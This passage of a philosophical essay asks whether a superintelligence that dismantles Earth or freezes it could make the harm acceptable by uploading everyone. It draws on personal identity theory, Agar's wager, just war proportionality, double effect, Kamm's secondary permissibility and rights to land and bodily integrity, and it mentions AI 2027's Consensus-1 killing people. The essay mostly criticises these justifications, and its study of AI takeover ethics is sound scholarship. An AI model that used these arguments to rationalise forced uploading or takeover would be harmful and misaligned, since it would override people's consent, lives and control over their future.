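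Olson tests whether Dave survives equally as both with a thought experiment. Kidnappers are going to scan you, start an upload and then torture either the upload or the person with your body, and you must choose which. If uploading preserves what matters in survival, a selfish person should be indifferent. But Olson would far rather they tortured the upload, and he suspects that a completely selfish person wouldn't care about the upload at all. Most people would probably choose as he does. He then argues that destructive uploading can't preserve what matters any better, since what matters between you and a later person shouldn't depend on who else exists. Parfit assumed the same in his arguments. Olson isn't very confident in this conclusion, and allows that he may be wrong about his own interests. People who think, like Hayworth, that our instincts about copies are unreliable will say that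 he is wrong about them.

### Organisms cannot be sent as data

Olson thinks these puzzles stem from a deeper problem, which is that people are material things. A material thing can replace all its matter gradually, as living bodies do, but not all at once. Moving it requires moving at least some of its matter, so a dog can't be sent by telegraph, however detailed the message.

His own view, animalism, is that each of us is a biological organism. A scan might leave the organism unharmed, injure it or scatter its atoms, but it never turns the organism into information and puts it in a computer. Each of us was once an embryo of a few dozen cells, which is not true of any computer. A common objection to animalism is that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would seem to go with it and leave most of the organism behind. But even if you are a brain and not a whole animal, a scan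 doesn't put you in the computer, because a brain is also a material thing and scanning doesn't move it there.

Many supporters of uploading reply that a person is a pattern. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks, which persists while the water changes. Olson answers that a pattern, in the sense of something that can exist in two places at once, doesn't do anything or change, whereas people fall asleep and wake up. A particular brain organised in a certain way can do that too, but then the brain is doing it, not the pattern, and uploading leaves the brain behind.

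In an excerpt from her book *Artificial You* published in Nautilus, the philosopher Susan Schneider argues against the pattern view using a story from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to move his mind into an android. He lies down in the scanner expecting to wake up cured, but climbs out still ill and realises that somebody else got the cure. Schneider thinks the pattern view leaves out a requirement of continuity in space and time. The Jake who walks out of the laboratory has followed an unbroken path since birth, whereas the android's supposed path jumps from one place to another at the moment of the scan.

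Schneider also argues, with Joseph Corabi, that uploading would leave a gap in a person's existence and that material things can't have such gaps. Olson agrees with their conclusion but says he can't understand their argument for the claim about gaps. That claim is open to doubt. A watch that a repairer takes apart and reassembles seems to be the same watch, and it isn't obvious that it existed while its parts lay on the bench. Unlike an upload, though, the watch gets its own parts back. Corabi and Schneider are also pessimistic about gradual uploading, because they think it raises the same problems.

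Olson thinks the best defence of the survival view is a theory on which things extend through time as well as space, and have earlier and later stages as parts. If any collection of stages makes up an object, then one object consists of your stages until the scan and the computer's stages afterwards. It would be conscious before and after the scan, and would have moved into the computer without any of its matter going there. But by the same reasoning, another object consists of your stages until midnight and your neighbour's from then on, and nobody facing a firing squad at dawn would be comforted by its survival. To count as a person, an object needs stages that matter to one another in the way your future matters to you. The dispute therefore depends again on the case of the kidnappers, where intuition favours the copy view without proving it.

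Olson imagines that the British Wittgenstein Society and its Austrian counterpart have the same scan of Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants to question a replica, to spare Wittgenstein himself. The Austrian society wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself to attract visitors. Both would have to do exactly the same thing. A machine that held everyone's scans would be in the same position. If it could make a replica of you from your scan, Olson sees no extra step by which it could bring you back instead.

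### If the upload is not conscious

Biological theories of consciousness lead to a bleaker version of the copy view, in which the person dies and no conscious copy takes their place. John Searle's Chinese Room is the best-known argument for doubting that computers can think. Searle imagines himself in a room, following an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to pass out in response to those that come in. His answers would convince a native speaker, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle says a computer doesn't understand either, however good its program. Agar (2011) illustrates the underlying idea in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* by pointing out that programming a computer to simulate the inside of a volcano doesn't make the computer erupt.

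Pigliucci questions Chalmers's assumption that each neuron could have a working substitute. Neurons grow, form connections, and release and respond to chemicals, and experiments would have to show whether silicon could do enough of this. Danaher thinks this is Pigliucci's strongest point. Engineers can build an artificial heart because everything a heart needs to do is visible from outside, but nobody can check from outside which details of a brain matter for experience. This is a good reason to doubt confident predictions of conscious uploads, but it doesn't refute Chalmers's argument, which concerns what would follow if the substitutes did everything neurons do.

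Asking the uploads wouldn't settle the question, since they would insist they were conscious whether or not they were. Agar suggests that if Searle is right, gradual replacement would be like Alzheimer's disease in a patient whose electronic assistant supplies each forgotten name, except that the patient probably knows about the assistant.

### Weber's middle position

Olson doubted that anyone believed a person could be uploaded gradually but not all at once. Weber has since defended that view, which he calls selective optimism, arguing that you keep the same brain only if it is replaced slowly. Keeping the same brain is enough for survival on what he calls the narrow psychological theory, which he considers the standard one. He points out that the standard biological theory can lead to the same view. On that theory, you survive as long as your organism does, and an organism might well survive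 the replacement of its brain.

Weber thinks that people probably survive completely if the replacement is slow enough and that borderline cases arise only at faster speeds. He suggests that indeterminate survival seems absurd in our own case because we picture the future from the inside, where we can't imagine half having an experience. This explanation is plausible, and cars and trees also raise the problem of borderline survival.

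If selective optimism is right, a superintelligence could move people without killing them, but it would have to replace each brain slowly and then keep that particular silicon brain rather than store the person as data. If they weighed as much as ordinary brains, eight billion silicon brains would come to about eleven million tonnes, which is very little for a machine that is dismantling a planet. On the biological theory, the organism has to stay alive, so people would still need air, food and somewhere to live, and the machine would free up almost no resources. Moravec's surgical patient, whose body dies at the end of the operation, survives on the narrow psychological theory but not on the biological one.

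### Agar's wager

Someone who can't decide between these views may still have to decide whether to upload. Agar argues that they should refuse. He models his argument, Searle's Wager, on Pascal's wager about belief in God. The argument originally concerned the chance that an upload wouldn't be conscious, but it works equally well for the chance that the upload would be somebody else. The first two rows below give Agar's choice, and the third adds a person whom a superintelligence is about to kill.

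| Choice | If the upload would be you | If it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, with a long life ahead | You live, and miss the larger enhancements | You live |
| Upload | You live, greatly enhanced | You die |
| Refuse, and the machine kills you anyway | You die | You die |

Agar first argued that any chance of death makes uploading irrational. Neil Levy objected in *Searle's Wager* that too many ordinary actions carry some chance of death for this rule to be usable. According to Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar conceded the point and now argues that the chance is substantial. His reason is that well-informed people such as Searle have considered the same arguments as everyone else and concluded that computers can't think. Someone who is 80% sure that these people are wrong may say so firmly in a seminar, but should hesitate to bet their life on it. Agar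 thinks that a 20% chance of death, or even a lower one, makes uploading irrational.

Let *p* be the probability that you survive as the upload, *U* the value to you of life as an upload, and *L* the value of the life you would have if you refused. Uploading has the higher expected value when *pU* is greater than *L*. If *p* is 0.8, *U* has to be more than 1.25 times *L*. A life thousands of times longer or richer would easily meet that condition, so Agar needs to show that *L* is already large and that *U* is not much larger.

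He argues that anyone able to upload will probably have medicine that adds more than a year to life expectancy every year, since that seems easier to achieve than copying a mind. He also argues that large gains are worth less to us than their size suggests. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, though both are worth $100,000 on average. He thinks health and a longer life would satisfy many of our desires, and that we have few desires only a vast machine intelligence could satisfy.

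For someone who will otherwise be killed, *L* is zero, so any chance of surviving as an upload is worth taking if the uploaded life would be worth living. Agar concedes this for the terminally ill, and Danaher adds that the choice depends on the options a person actually has, not on which technology was likely to arrive first. The wager therefore fails for people facing death from a superintelligence that has already decided to take the planet. Whether the uploaded life would be worth living is a serious concern, though, because the superintelligence might sell the scan to anyone.

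But the wager still applies to the machine, which is choosing between sparing people and uploading them. *L* is zero only if the machine makes it so. If it thought there was a 20% chance that destructive scanning kills, scanning eight billion people would carry an expected toll of 1.6 billion deaths. Either everyone would die or no one would, since the same theory of identity is true of all of them. A volunteer may accept a one-in-five risk of death for a better life, but it is much harder to justify taking that risk on behalf of everyone else when they could be left alone.

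### A killing followed by a creation

If the copy view is right, destructive uploading kills one person and creates another, and a good life for the second does not compensate the first. A surgeon may break your ribs to restart your heart because you get the benefit. But if a driver kills a pedestrian and gives a fortune to the pedestrian's identical twin, the pedestrian has not been compensated. Olson also ties compensation to identity, saying that if a future person is you, that person can deserve compensation for your efforts now. The uploads might well thank the machine for saving them, but on the copy view they would be forgiving it for what it did to other people, and they would owe it their existence.

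Philosophers have discussed trades of this kind mainly for farm animals. Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a happy hen and replaces it with an equally happy one that would not otherwise have existed. If killing is wrong only because it removes a good life from the world, the new hen seems to make up for the loss. In *Practical Ethics*, Peter Singer accepted that this replaceability argument might hold for animals with no sense of their own future. He denied that it held for people, because people have preferences about the rest of their lives, and satisfying a replacement's preferences does not satisfy theirs.

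The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that Singer couldn't justify this exception. If satisfying preferences is what counts, new satisfied preferences should be able to make up for old thwarted ones, just as new pleasures make up for lost ones. Singer answered by comparing an unsatisfied preference to a debt. Creating a person creates new debts, and satisfying that person's preferences can at best cancel those, leaving the old ones outstanding. This explains why people aren't replaceable, but it also seems to imply that creating someone who gets nearly everything they want is slightly bad, because some debt remains. Singer recognised the difficulty and later moved to a form of utilitarianism that counts pleasure and suffering instead of preferences, where this defence isn't available.

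Tom Regan made a more basic objection. He argued that utilitarianism treats individuals like cups and values only what is in them, which implies that smashing a cup is fine if someone pours the same amount into another. Person-affecting views can explain his objection while still judging outcomes by welfare. Suppose a woman has 40 good years left, and an upload that replaced her would have 1,000 equally good ones. On the total view, replacing her produces a net gain of 960 good years. On a person-affecting view, she loses 40 good years and nothing offsets the loss, because the upload would have lost nothing by never existing. The result would be the same even if the upload lived for a million years.

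Total utilitarians usually soften their view of killing by pointing to its side effects, above all the fear it causes among the living. If a superintelligence scanned everyone at once, without warning, nobody would be left to be afraid, except perhaps the uploads, who might wonder when something better would replace them. So a total utilitarian who accepts the copy view could still approve of the exchange, but would have no particular reason to prefer newcomers who resemble the dead over strangers who were just as happy and needed no more resources to run.

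### What a copy could do for the dead

Even on this view, a copy can preserve some of what mattered to the person who died. Chalmers says that if he died and his exact twin lived on, this might be "some consolation", though much worse for him than surviving. Singer's point about preferences is also weaker here than it is for hens, because the upload inherits the dead person's preferences, and many of these concern the world rather than the person's own experiences. A copy could fulfil a mathematician's wish to have a theorem proved or a translator's wish to have a cycle of poems finished, but not a wish by either of them to see the finished work themselves.

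A copy does the most good when it returns to the people the dead person left behind. Parfit's dying man could take comfort that his replica would bring up his children, because the children were still alive. When a machine scans everyone, the children die too, on the copy view. A copy of the mother brings up a copy of the daughter, perhaps very happily, but the mother wanted her daughter to live. Each person therefore has less consolation when everyone is copied than they would have if they alone had died and been copied.

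Projects that depend on Earth also fare badly. Nobody can restore a river after a machine has taken the planet apart, and restoring a simulated one would be a different project. Even the theorem and the poems are safe only while the copies still care about them. Agar suspects that radical enhancement would remove our desire to keep our commitments rather than our ability to keep them, and he thinks most parents would find it as chilling to stop caring about their children as to be unable to protect them. A machine that wanted to do something for the dead would have to run their copies and leave them recognisably human. If the copies weren't conscious, they could still finish the translation, but no conscious reader would be left.

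## The view that preservation makes the harm proportionate

A defender of preservation doesn't have to settle whether an upload is the original person. Suppose a superintelligence encloses the sun to power a very great good, and Earth freezes as a side effect. If it does nothing for the eight billion people there, they lose everything. If it uploads them first, they may survive, and even if they don't, their copies may carry on some of what they cared about. The good is the same in both cases but the harm is smaller in the second, so a takeover that would have been disproportionate might become proportionate. The argument draws on the duty to reduce foreseen harm, which many supporters of double effect accept.

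### Walzer's requirement

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) retells a story from the memoirs of Frank Richards, an enlisted soldier in the First World War. Richards had to clear cellars where German soldiers might be hiding, and the safest way was to throw in a bomb before looking inside. In one village he knew that some cellars held civilians, so he and another man shouted down before throwing anything. At one cellar they shouted twice, heard nothing and were about to pull the pins when a young woman came up the steps. She and her family had been too frightened to answer.

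If there had been Germans in the cellar, the shouting could have got Richards killed. Under the traditional doctrine of double effect, he could have thrown the bomb without warning, because he was aiming at soldiers, civilian deaths would have served no purpose of his, and the number of such deaths over many cellars would probably have been acceptable. Walzer thinks that Richards nevertheless owed the family a warning, and that merely not intending to kill civilians is too easy. He therefore extends the condition on intention to require that the agent also try to minimise the foreseen harm, "accepting costs to himself".

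Free French pilots accepted such risks when they bombed factories in occupied France from a very low altitude, which was more accurate but more dangerous for them. In 1943, British and Norwegian officials sent commandos to destroy a heavy-water plant at Vemork in Norway, because an air raid was more likely to injure civilians. Thirty-four men died in the first attempt, and a smaller team succeeded in the second. Walzer asks soldiers to accept risk up to roughly the point where any more would almost certainly doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

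The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* finds Walzer convincing on this point. It also cites the Red Cross's list of customary rules of war, which require attackers to give civilians effective warning where circumstances permit and to move those under their control away from military targets where feasible. If the survival view is right, uploading everyone before the cold arrives is an evacuation of this kind. A machine that delayed its project to carry out the evacuation would act somewhat as Richards did, and certainly better than a machine that froze Earth for the same reason and saved no one.

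The comparison with Richards is imperfect, though, because he risked his life, whereas storing the scans would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources. Walzer also wants the agent to reduce the harm as far as possible, so uploading people would fall short if the machine could leave them where they are without an unbearable sacrifice. He adds that due care doesn't replace proportionality, so attackers who have taken every precaution must still call off the attack if it would kill too many people for the value of the target. Preservation therefore has to reduce the harm enough to make it proportionate, and how much that requires depends on how one weighs harms against goods.

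### When the good is too large

Under one simple method, an act is proportionate if its total benefits exceed its total harms. This method gives a superintelligence its strongest reason to take Earth, but the philosopher Thomas Hurka rejects it in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), an essay on just war theory.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, one ordinary death counts as one unit of harm, so freezing Earth does eight billion units. Uploading everyone is assumed to remove 90% of this, leaving 800 million, and the good the machine can do with the sun's energy is assumed to be worth 10²⁰ units. The net good is then 99,999,999,992,000,000,000 units without preservation and 99,999,999,999,200,000,000 with it. The good far outweighs the harm in both cases, so preservation isn't what makes the takeover proportionate.

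Even if harms get extra weight, a large enough good can outweigh them. Hurka notes that moral views that restrict killing without forbidding it absolutely may allow killing one innocent person to save a hundred or a thousand others, but not to save two. Let *w* be the weight of a unit of harm relative to a unit of good, *G* the good, *H* the harm without preservation, and *r* the fraction of the harm that preservation removes. The takeover is proportionate without preservation if *G* is greater than *wH*, and with preservation if *G* is greater than (1 − *r*)*wH*. Preservation changes the verdict only if *G* falls between these two amounts.

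| Good (invented) | Weight on harm | Weighted harm without preservation | Weighted harm with preservation | Proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1 | 8 × 10⁹ | 8 × 10⁸ | Either way |
| 10²⁰ | 1,000 | 8 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹¹ | Either way |
| 4 × 10¹² | 1,000 | 8 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹¹ | Only with preservation |
| 4 × 10¹¹ | 1,000 | 8 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹¹ | Neither way |

Simple adding can even count against preservation. With the invented numbers, uploading everyone prevents 7.2 billion units of harm, which is about one part in 14 billion of the good at stake. If the good built up evenly over a billion years, that share would take about 26 days to build up. If scanning everyone delayed the whole project by a month, a machine would therefore do more good by not scanning them. Walzer's requirement would presumably have the machine accept the delay, but someone who relies on adding can't also apply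 that requirement.

Preservation does matter to the necessity condition. In Hurka's account, this condition repeats the proportionality calculation for each alternative and permits an act only if its balance of good and harm is better than any other's. If scanning is quick and takes few resources, a takeover with scans is better than the same takeover without them, so the machine must scan people if it is going to take Earth. But this comparison doesn't establish whether it may take Earth, and a full ranking would have to include leaving people alone.

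Hurka's own view of proportionality is more restrictive, because it counts only some goods. The main one is achieving the war's just cause, such as stopping aggression or mass violations of rights. Some further aims, such as deterring future aggressors, count once there is a just cause but can't justify starting a war on their own. Other goods don't count. The Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s, but a nation can't justify an otherwise disproportionate war by the growth it will bring. It also can't appeal to the pleasure that soldiers bored with training would get from fighting, or to the great art a war might inspire.

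By this standard, creating vast numbers of happy new minds looks more like ending a depression than stopping a massacre. It may be very good without being the kind of good that justifies killing people. Governments build roads partly for convenience, knowing that some people will die on them, so one could object that rules for armies don't apply to everything else. But no government would build a road that was certain to kill everybody in the country, and ordinary roads impose a small risk on people who mostly benefit from them.

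If the new minds don't count, the only remaining good is what the machine does for people who already exist, such as protecting them from a hostile rival or curing their diseases. This good is closer in size to the harm, since the same people receive both, so preservation could reduce the harm enough to make it proportionate. The argument therefore works best for someone who has already set aside the astronomical good of creating new minds, which was the machine's main reason for taking the planet.

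Hurka also holds that proportionality compares an act with something the agent could permissibly have done instead. A nation planning a very destructive war for a trivial cause can't defend it by saying that it would otherwise have fought an even worse one. Likewise, a machine can't make a forced upload proportionate by pointing out that it would otherwise have let everyone freeze, unless letting them freeze would have been permissible.

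### Whether a destructive scan is an intended harm

Even if preservation reduces the harm enough to make it proportionate, it may change the kind of harm the machine does. *Failures of Just War Theory* (Kamm, 2004) describes a common test for whether an agent intends a harm. The test is to imagine that the agent acts and the harm somehow doesn't happen, but everything else stays the same. If this would give the agent a reason not to act, the agent intends the harm. By this test, a machine that takes the sunlight doesn't intend anyone to freeze.

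Destructive scanning complicates this because the machine takes each brain apart on purpose. One traditional statement of double effect requires the good effect to come directly from the act, not from the bad effect. Here the upload exists only because the machine destroyed the brain, so the machine may have begun to harm people as a means while trying to soften a side effect.

The machine could answer that it wanted the information, not the damage. It would have been just as satisfied if the scanner had left every brain intact, so by Kamm's test it didn't intend to destroy the brains. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) explains why supporters of the doctrine are wary of such answers. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined a terror bomber who needs civilians only to look dead until their government surrenders. If that is all the bomber intends, hardly anyone who kills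 intends to kill, and the doctrine forbids almost nothing.

It doesn't help to say that anything very close to an intended effect is also intended, because McMahan gives a counterexample in which someone's only defence against a murderous attacker is a flamethrower. The defender plausibly intends to stop the attacker but not to kill him, even though the flames will certainly do both. Philosophers call the difficulty of deciding when such close effects count as intended the problem of closeness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged.

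Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by asking whether the agent deliberately involves people in something that serves the agent's purpose, and harms them by doing so. He called this direct agency and thought it needed a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency. The terror bomber's act is direct agency because he wants his bombs to hit those particular civilians, whether or not he intends their deaths. Destructive scanning is also direct agency, because the machine deliberately takes apart the person's brain, while letting the person freeze is indirect.

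McMahan objects that Quinn's version covers too much. Summoning somebody for jury duty deliberately involves them in a plan and takes away some of their liberty, but it isn't suspect in the way terror bombing is. Quinn answered that directness matters only when the act would violate a right anyway. McMahan finds problems with that restriction too, but the restriction wouldn't exempt the scanner if people have a right not to have their brains taken apart without permission.

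Surgery is a more useful comparison. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient deliberately exposes them to a risk of death, because the risk without the operation is higher. This is direct agency, and harmful if the patient dies, but few people object to it. Quinn's objection to direct harm, as Kamm reports it, was that it treats people as available for our profit. A surgeon trying to save the patient doesn't do that, and neither does a machine that scans you so that you can go on living, but a machine that scans you to sell your brain-state to aliens does. The comparison also depends on the person who is scanned being the one who wakes up, and on the copy view they are not.

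A machine could keep the deaths a side effect by waiting for the cold to kill everyone and scanning the bodies afterwards, so that it never took apart a living brain. But waiting could make the scans worse, and many people would presumably prefer an earlier scan if they were going to freeze anyway. It would be strange if the doctrine required the machine to ignore that preference.

Quinn's version isn't absolute, so a large enough good can justify direct harm. A good worth 10²⁰ deaths would meet almost any fixed threshold. But a defender who relies on this faces the difficulty about adding again, because a good large enough to justify taking apart eight billion people's brains would also justify letting those people freeze.

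### Kamm's secondary permissibility

Kamm has proposed a principle, which she calls secondary permissibility, for cases in which harming someone deliberately would be better for that person than a permissible side effect. Suppose it would be wrong to paralyse someone's legs as a means to a greater good, but permissible to pursue that good in a way that kills the person as a side effect. Kamm thinks the agent may then paralyse the person instead.

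Pummer (2022), in *Contrastive consent and secondary permissibility*, sets out the idea with three cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five strangers:

- In Turn, you can save the five only by turning the trolley onto a bystander, which kills him. Most people think you may.
- In Hurl, you can save them only by hurling the bystander at the trolley, which stops it and paralyses him from the waist down. Most people think you may not, although paralysis is a smaller harm than death.
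- In TurnHurl, you can do either. Most people think that you may now hurl him and that you may no longer turn the trolley.

The usual explanation of the difference between Turn and Hurl is that turning the trolley kills the bystander as a side effect, while hurling him uses his body as a means. In TurnHurl, turning the trolley would harm him more than hurling him would, and it seems perverse to kill him to obey a rule against using him.

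When this argument is applied to preservation, freezing everyone corresponds to turning the trolley, and destructive scanning corresponds to hurling the bystander. If the machine may let people freeze for the good it is pursuing, and they lose less by being scanned, then it may scan them even though scanning would otherwise be wrong, and it would be wrong to let them freeze unscanned. This would answer the objection that destructive scanning turns a side effect into a means.

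The cases differ in one respect that favours preservation. Hurling the bystander stops the trolley, but scanning people doesn't produce any of the sun's energy. In a closer case, the bystander's foot is stuck in the side track, and you cut it off to get him clear before turning the trolley. That is easier to accept than hurling him, because the amputation is for his own benefit.

But the principle applies only if the harm is smaller for the same person. It may be smaller on the survival view, since the person loses a body and a planet but not their life, whereas on the copy view they die in either case. Kamm allows an agent to kill someone as a means when that person would permissibly have died anyway. In her example, an agent could achieve a great good either by an act that kills Joe and Jim as a side effect or by deliberately killing Joe alone. She thinks the agent may kill Joe, partly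 because he is no worse off and Jim is much better off. If scanning kills everyone the cold would have killed, nobody is spared as Jim is.

Kamm adds that the substitute must be the least harmful option for that person that the agent could reasonably choose. Destructive scanning would therefore not qualify if a harmless scan were available, or if the machine could move people to safety in their own bodies.

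### Graham's two conditions

Kamm describes the deliberate harm as a substitute for something the agent may do, but most people think the agent in TurnHurl may not turn the trolley. Pummer credits Peter Graham with a more plausible reading, from *"Secondary Permissibility" and the Ethics of Harming* (Graham, 2021), and states it with two conditions.

Proportionality, in this sense, requires that an act's harm not be too large, given the good the act achieves and how the two are causally related. It doesn't depend on what alternatives are available. Killing one person as a side effect of saving five is proportionate, but paralysing one person as a means of saving five is not. Necessity requires that no proportionate alternative would achieve the same good with less harm.

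Secondary permissibility is then an exception to the first condition. A disproportionate harm can still be permissible if some alternative would achieve the same good, harm the same person more and be proportionate. In TurnHurl, you may hurl the bystander because turning the trolley would have been proportionate and worse for him. Once hurling him is allowed, turning the trolley fails the necessity condition.

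Preservation therefore depends on a prior permission. Destructive scanning gets the exception only if freezing eight billion people is proportionate, however much milder scanning is. If freezing is proportionate, scanning gets the exception and the machine must prefer it. Scanning can't make freezing proportionate, because its own exception depends on freezing already being proportionate.

### Contrastive consent

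Pummer thinks this account is incomplete. The bystander in TurnHurl might say that he is indifferent between the two harms, that you may do neither, and that he isn't permitting you to use his body instead of turning the trolley onto him. Pummer thinks hurling him is still wrong in that case. In the ordinary version, we assume that he would prefer paralysis to death and would say so.

The bystander would then be giving contrastive consent. Someone who says "don't come into my house, but if you're going to, take your shoes off" hasn't invited anyone in. A visitor who enters in socks still wrongs them by entering, but avoids the further wrong of wearing shoes inside. Likewise, the bystander can permit you to hurl him rather than turn the trolley onto him, without permitting you to harm him at all.

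A person in the path of a superintelligence might say, "Leave us alone, but if you are going to freeze us, scan me first." That person accepts a scan as an alternative to freezing, but not as an alternative to staying on Earth. If the superintelligence asked everybody to choose between freezing and a scan, and nine in ten chose the scan, it would have learned something about how to treat them, but it would not have their agreement to the takeover.

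Contrastive consent also doesn't always make the chosen act permissible. Pummer imagines a murderer who is deciding whether to freeze or burn a victim. If the victim asks to be frozen, the murderer ought to freeze rather than burn them, but the killing is still murder. Contrastive consent to one harm over another can make the first permissible only if the second was already permissible. Pummer suggests that the agent must also be someone who would in fact have done one if not the other. If you would otherwise have left the bystander unharmed, his preference for paralysis over death arguably gives you no permission to paralyse him.

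Some people would refuse even contrastive consent. A woman who holds the copy view might expect to die either way, and might rather spend her last hours with her family than in a scanner. On Pummer's account, the machine may not scan her. He makes an exception when one person's refusal would lead to another's death. Suppose turning the trolley would kill two people, while hurling one of them would only paralyse that person and would save the other. He thinks you may hurl that person without their contrastive consent. This exception wouldn't normally apply to the woman, because scanning her saves nobody else.

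In *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, Graham (2023) replies that nobody needs to say anything so peculiar. If the bystander were indifferent between paralysis and death, surely you may choose paralysis. Graham thinks that, at most, the bystander must not actively prefer that you turn the trolley onto him.

Graham also denies that harming someone as a means is in itself worse than harming someone as a side effect. Suppose you can save a stranger from a broken toe by pressing one of two buttons. The first has a tiny chance of turning a trolley onto A and killing him. The second has the same chance of throwing B in front of the trolley and paralysing him. Graham thinks a conscientious person would clearly press the second, although it risks using B as a means. The example is persuasive when we don't know people's wishes, but less so when someone has expressly refused,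 as in the case Pummer relies on.

The woman who would rather die with her family than in a scanner has an active preference, so Graham's view might protect her too. But he limits what such a preference can justify. If hurling the bystander would merely break his arm, his preference for death wouldn't entitle you to kill him. A machine convinced of the survival view might therefore regard the scan as a minor injury and override her. She would answer that the scan is death, and which comparison is right depends on how the identity dispute is resolved.

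### Objections to the principle

Some philosophers reject secondary permissibility altogether. Schwartz (2016), in *Against substitutive harm*, argues that the victims of such harm are worse off than they would otherwise permissibly have been. He sees no moral difference between the harm Kamm allows and ordinary cases of harming someone as a means, which she and others condemn.

His objection seems especially strong against Kamm's extension of her principle. Suppose that an air force may bomb a munitions factory, killing bystanders as a side effect, but decides not to because it doesn't want to cause their deaths. It then learns that it could achieve the same good by deliberately killing one of the bystanders to spread terror. Kamm thinks it may kill him, since he would have lived only because the air force chose not to bomb. But the killing still takes away a life he would have had. Pummer's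 requirement that the agent would otherwise have done the permissible act rules out this killing. Under Kamm's extension, a superintelligence that never intended to let Earth freeze could still scan everyone, because letting them freeze would have been permissible.

Øverland (2016) raises a different objection in *Why Kamm's Principle of Secondary Permissibility Cannot Save the Doctrine of Double Effect*. The doctrine can permit an agent to kill a group of people as a side effect but forbid deliberately killing fewer of them, which looks absurd. Its supporters may use Kamm's principle to explain why the agent may kill the smaller number. Øverland argues that the principle then allows killings that are contrary to the doctrine's spirit.

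If a machine may freeze eight billion people as a side effect, Kamm's principle would seem to let it deliberately kill one billion of them, provided that this achieved the same good, spared the rest and was the least harmful option. Kamm might accept that, since she defends terror killing in some cases of this form. But anyone who values double effect because it forbids such killings would have to give up most of it to accept her principle. They could still accept the case for scanning as a kind of rescue, like the amputation on the track, but they would need to base it on an account of rescue rather than on Kamm's more general principle.

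### The permission the argument needs

Even supporters of secondary permissibility can use it to justify preservation only if killing the same people as a side effect was already permissible. The trolley cases don't establish that. In Turn, five people will die if you do nothing, whereas nobody will die if a machine that would use Earth's resources to create new minds does nothing. Everyone alive is on the side track, and the people it would benefit don't exist yet. Believing that you may turn a trolley to save five strangers doesn't commit you to believing that you may turn it to create five people, or 10²⁰.

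Freezing Earth might be permissible, however, if people there were about to die from something the machine hadn't caused, such as another AI that would kill them all and that the machine could defeat only by using the sun's energy. Uploading people first would then give them a chance of survival they wouldn't otherwise have had. Preservation would plausibly be both proportionate and necessary in this case, because the machine would be harming the same people it was trying to save.

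The question of whether the harm is proportionate doesn't arise for the killings in *AI 2027*, because Consensus-1 intends them. Its weapons work by killing the people they infect, even though it might say, like Bennett's bomber, that it only wanted people gone.

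## The view that forced preservation violates rights even if everyone survives

Suppose that the survival view is true, and a superintelligence painlessly scans everybody, takes the planet apart, and wakes all eight billion people in a simulated Earth without disease or poverty. Nobody has died, and many people are delighted. Others say that the superintelligence had no right to do this. They needn't disagree with Chalmers or Parfit about what a person is, because their objection is that it scanned them and took their planet without asking.

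### What the survivors have lost

People who are uploaded by force lose their bodies. A simulated body might be healthier, but most people think that nobody may replace parts of them without permission, even with something better. If a surgeon replaced a sleeping patient's healthy kidney with an excellent artificial one, the patient could object without having to show that she felt worse.

They have also lost their homes. In the Carnegie Council interview *Anna Stilz on Occupancy Rights* (2013), the political philosopher Anna Stilz bases the right to live in a particular place on "located life plans", the projects, relationships and commitments that are fundamental to someone's life and depend on a place. She says she came to this view by thinking about cases of removal. A family that fishes an estuary might lose less as uploads than as refugees, since the machine could simulate the estuary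 and the fish. But people who tend their ancestors' graves on a hillside care about the hillside where their ancestors are actually buried, which a simulation would not give them.

Heyward (2020) argues that the same interest supports a second right, against "nonspatial removal". The phrase seems to fit the months in *AI 2027* when Consensus-1 covers the prairies with factories and solar panels, because anyone whose way of life depended on the prairie loses that way of life without moving.

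Some of what the superintelligence takes belonged to nobody. Many people who will never see a blue whale are glad that blue whales exist and want them to go on living whether or not anybody is watching. A simulation could show these people whales, but it wouldn't satisfy their wish for the real ones to go on living.

Governments that clear people off land often offer them money or another house. Tens of millions of people in China have faced expropriation and eviction during urbanisation. The legal scholar Eva Pils argues that some of these takings dispossessed people and also denied them dignity, meaning respect for their moral worth and autonomy. Money and resettlement may fail to reflect that harm because they turn the dispute into an economic one. Compensating uploaded people with a larger house in a simulation would have the same problem.

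The most serious loss is probably control. The uploads could hold elections, but the winners couldn't overrule the superintelligence on anything that mattered to its goals, including whether to keep running them. It could pause, copy or edit them at any time. They would have a complaint even if it never mistreated them, because nothing would protect them if it decided to.

### Why full compensation might not be enough

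The machine might answer that it has compensated people for all this with centuries of good life. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, pictures a person's rights as a boundary and asks why we should forbid anyone to cross it if they fully compensate the victim. He defines full compensation as enough to leave the victim no worse off than without the crossing. Some injuries may be impossible to compensate, but when full compensation is possible, it isn't obvious what the victim could still object to.

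One of Nozick's reasons for forbidding attacks outright, even when the attacker can pay compensation, is the fear they cause. A man who hears that somebody got $2,000 for a broken arm may think this a good bargain. But if a stranger tells him that his own arm may be broken next month for the same sum, he will spend the month afraid. An attacker could compensate his victims for their fear, but nobody would compensate the people who feared an attack and escaped it.

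The argument from fear is hard to apply to a machine that scans everyone at once without warning, because nobody spends a month waiting and nobody escapes. The uploads would become afraid afterwards, when they realised that the machine moves people whenever it has a better use for their space. Nozick wonders in a footnote whether somebody who imposes a risk could hand out tranquillisers. A machine that ran people's minds could calm them much more thoroughly. If fear were the only objection, calming them would remove the wrong, and few people would accept that.

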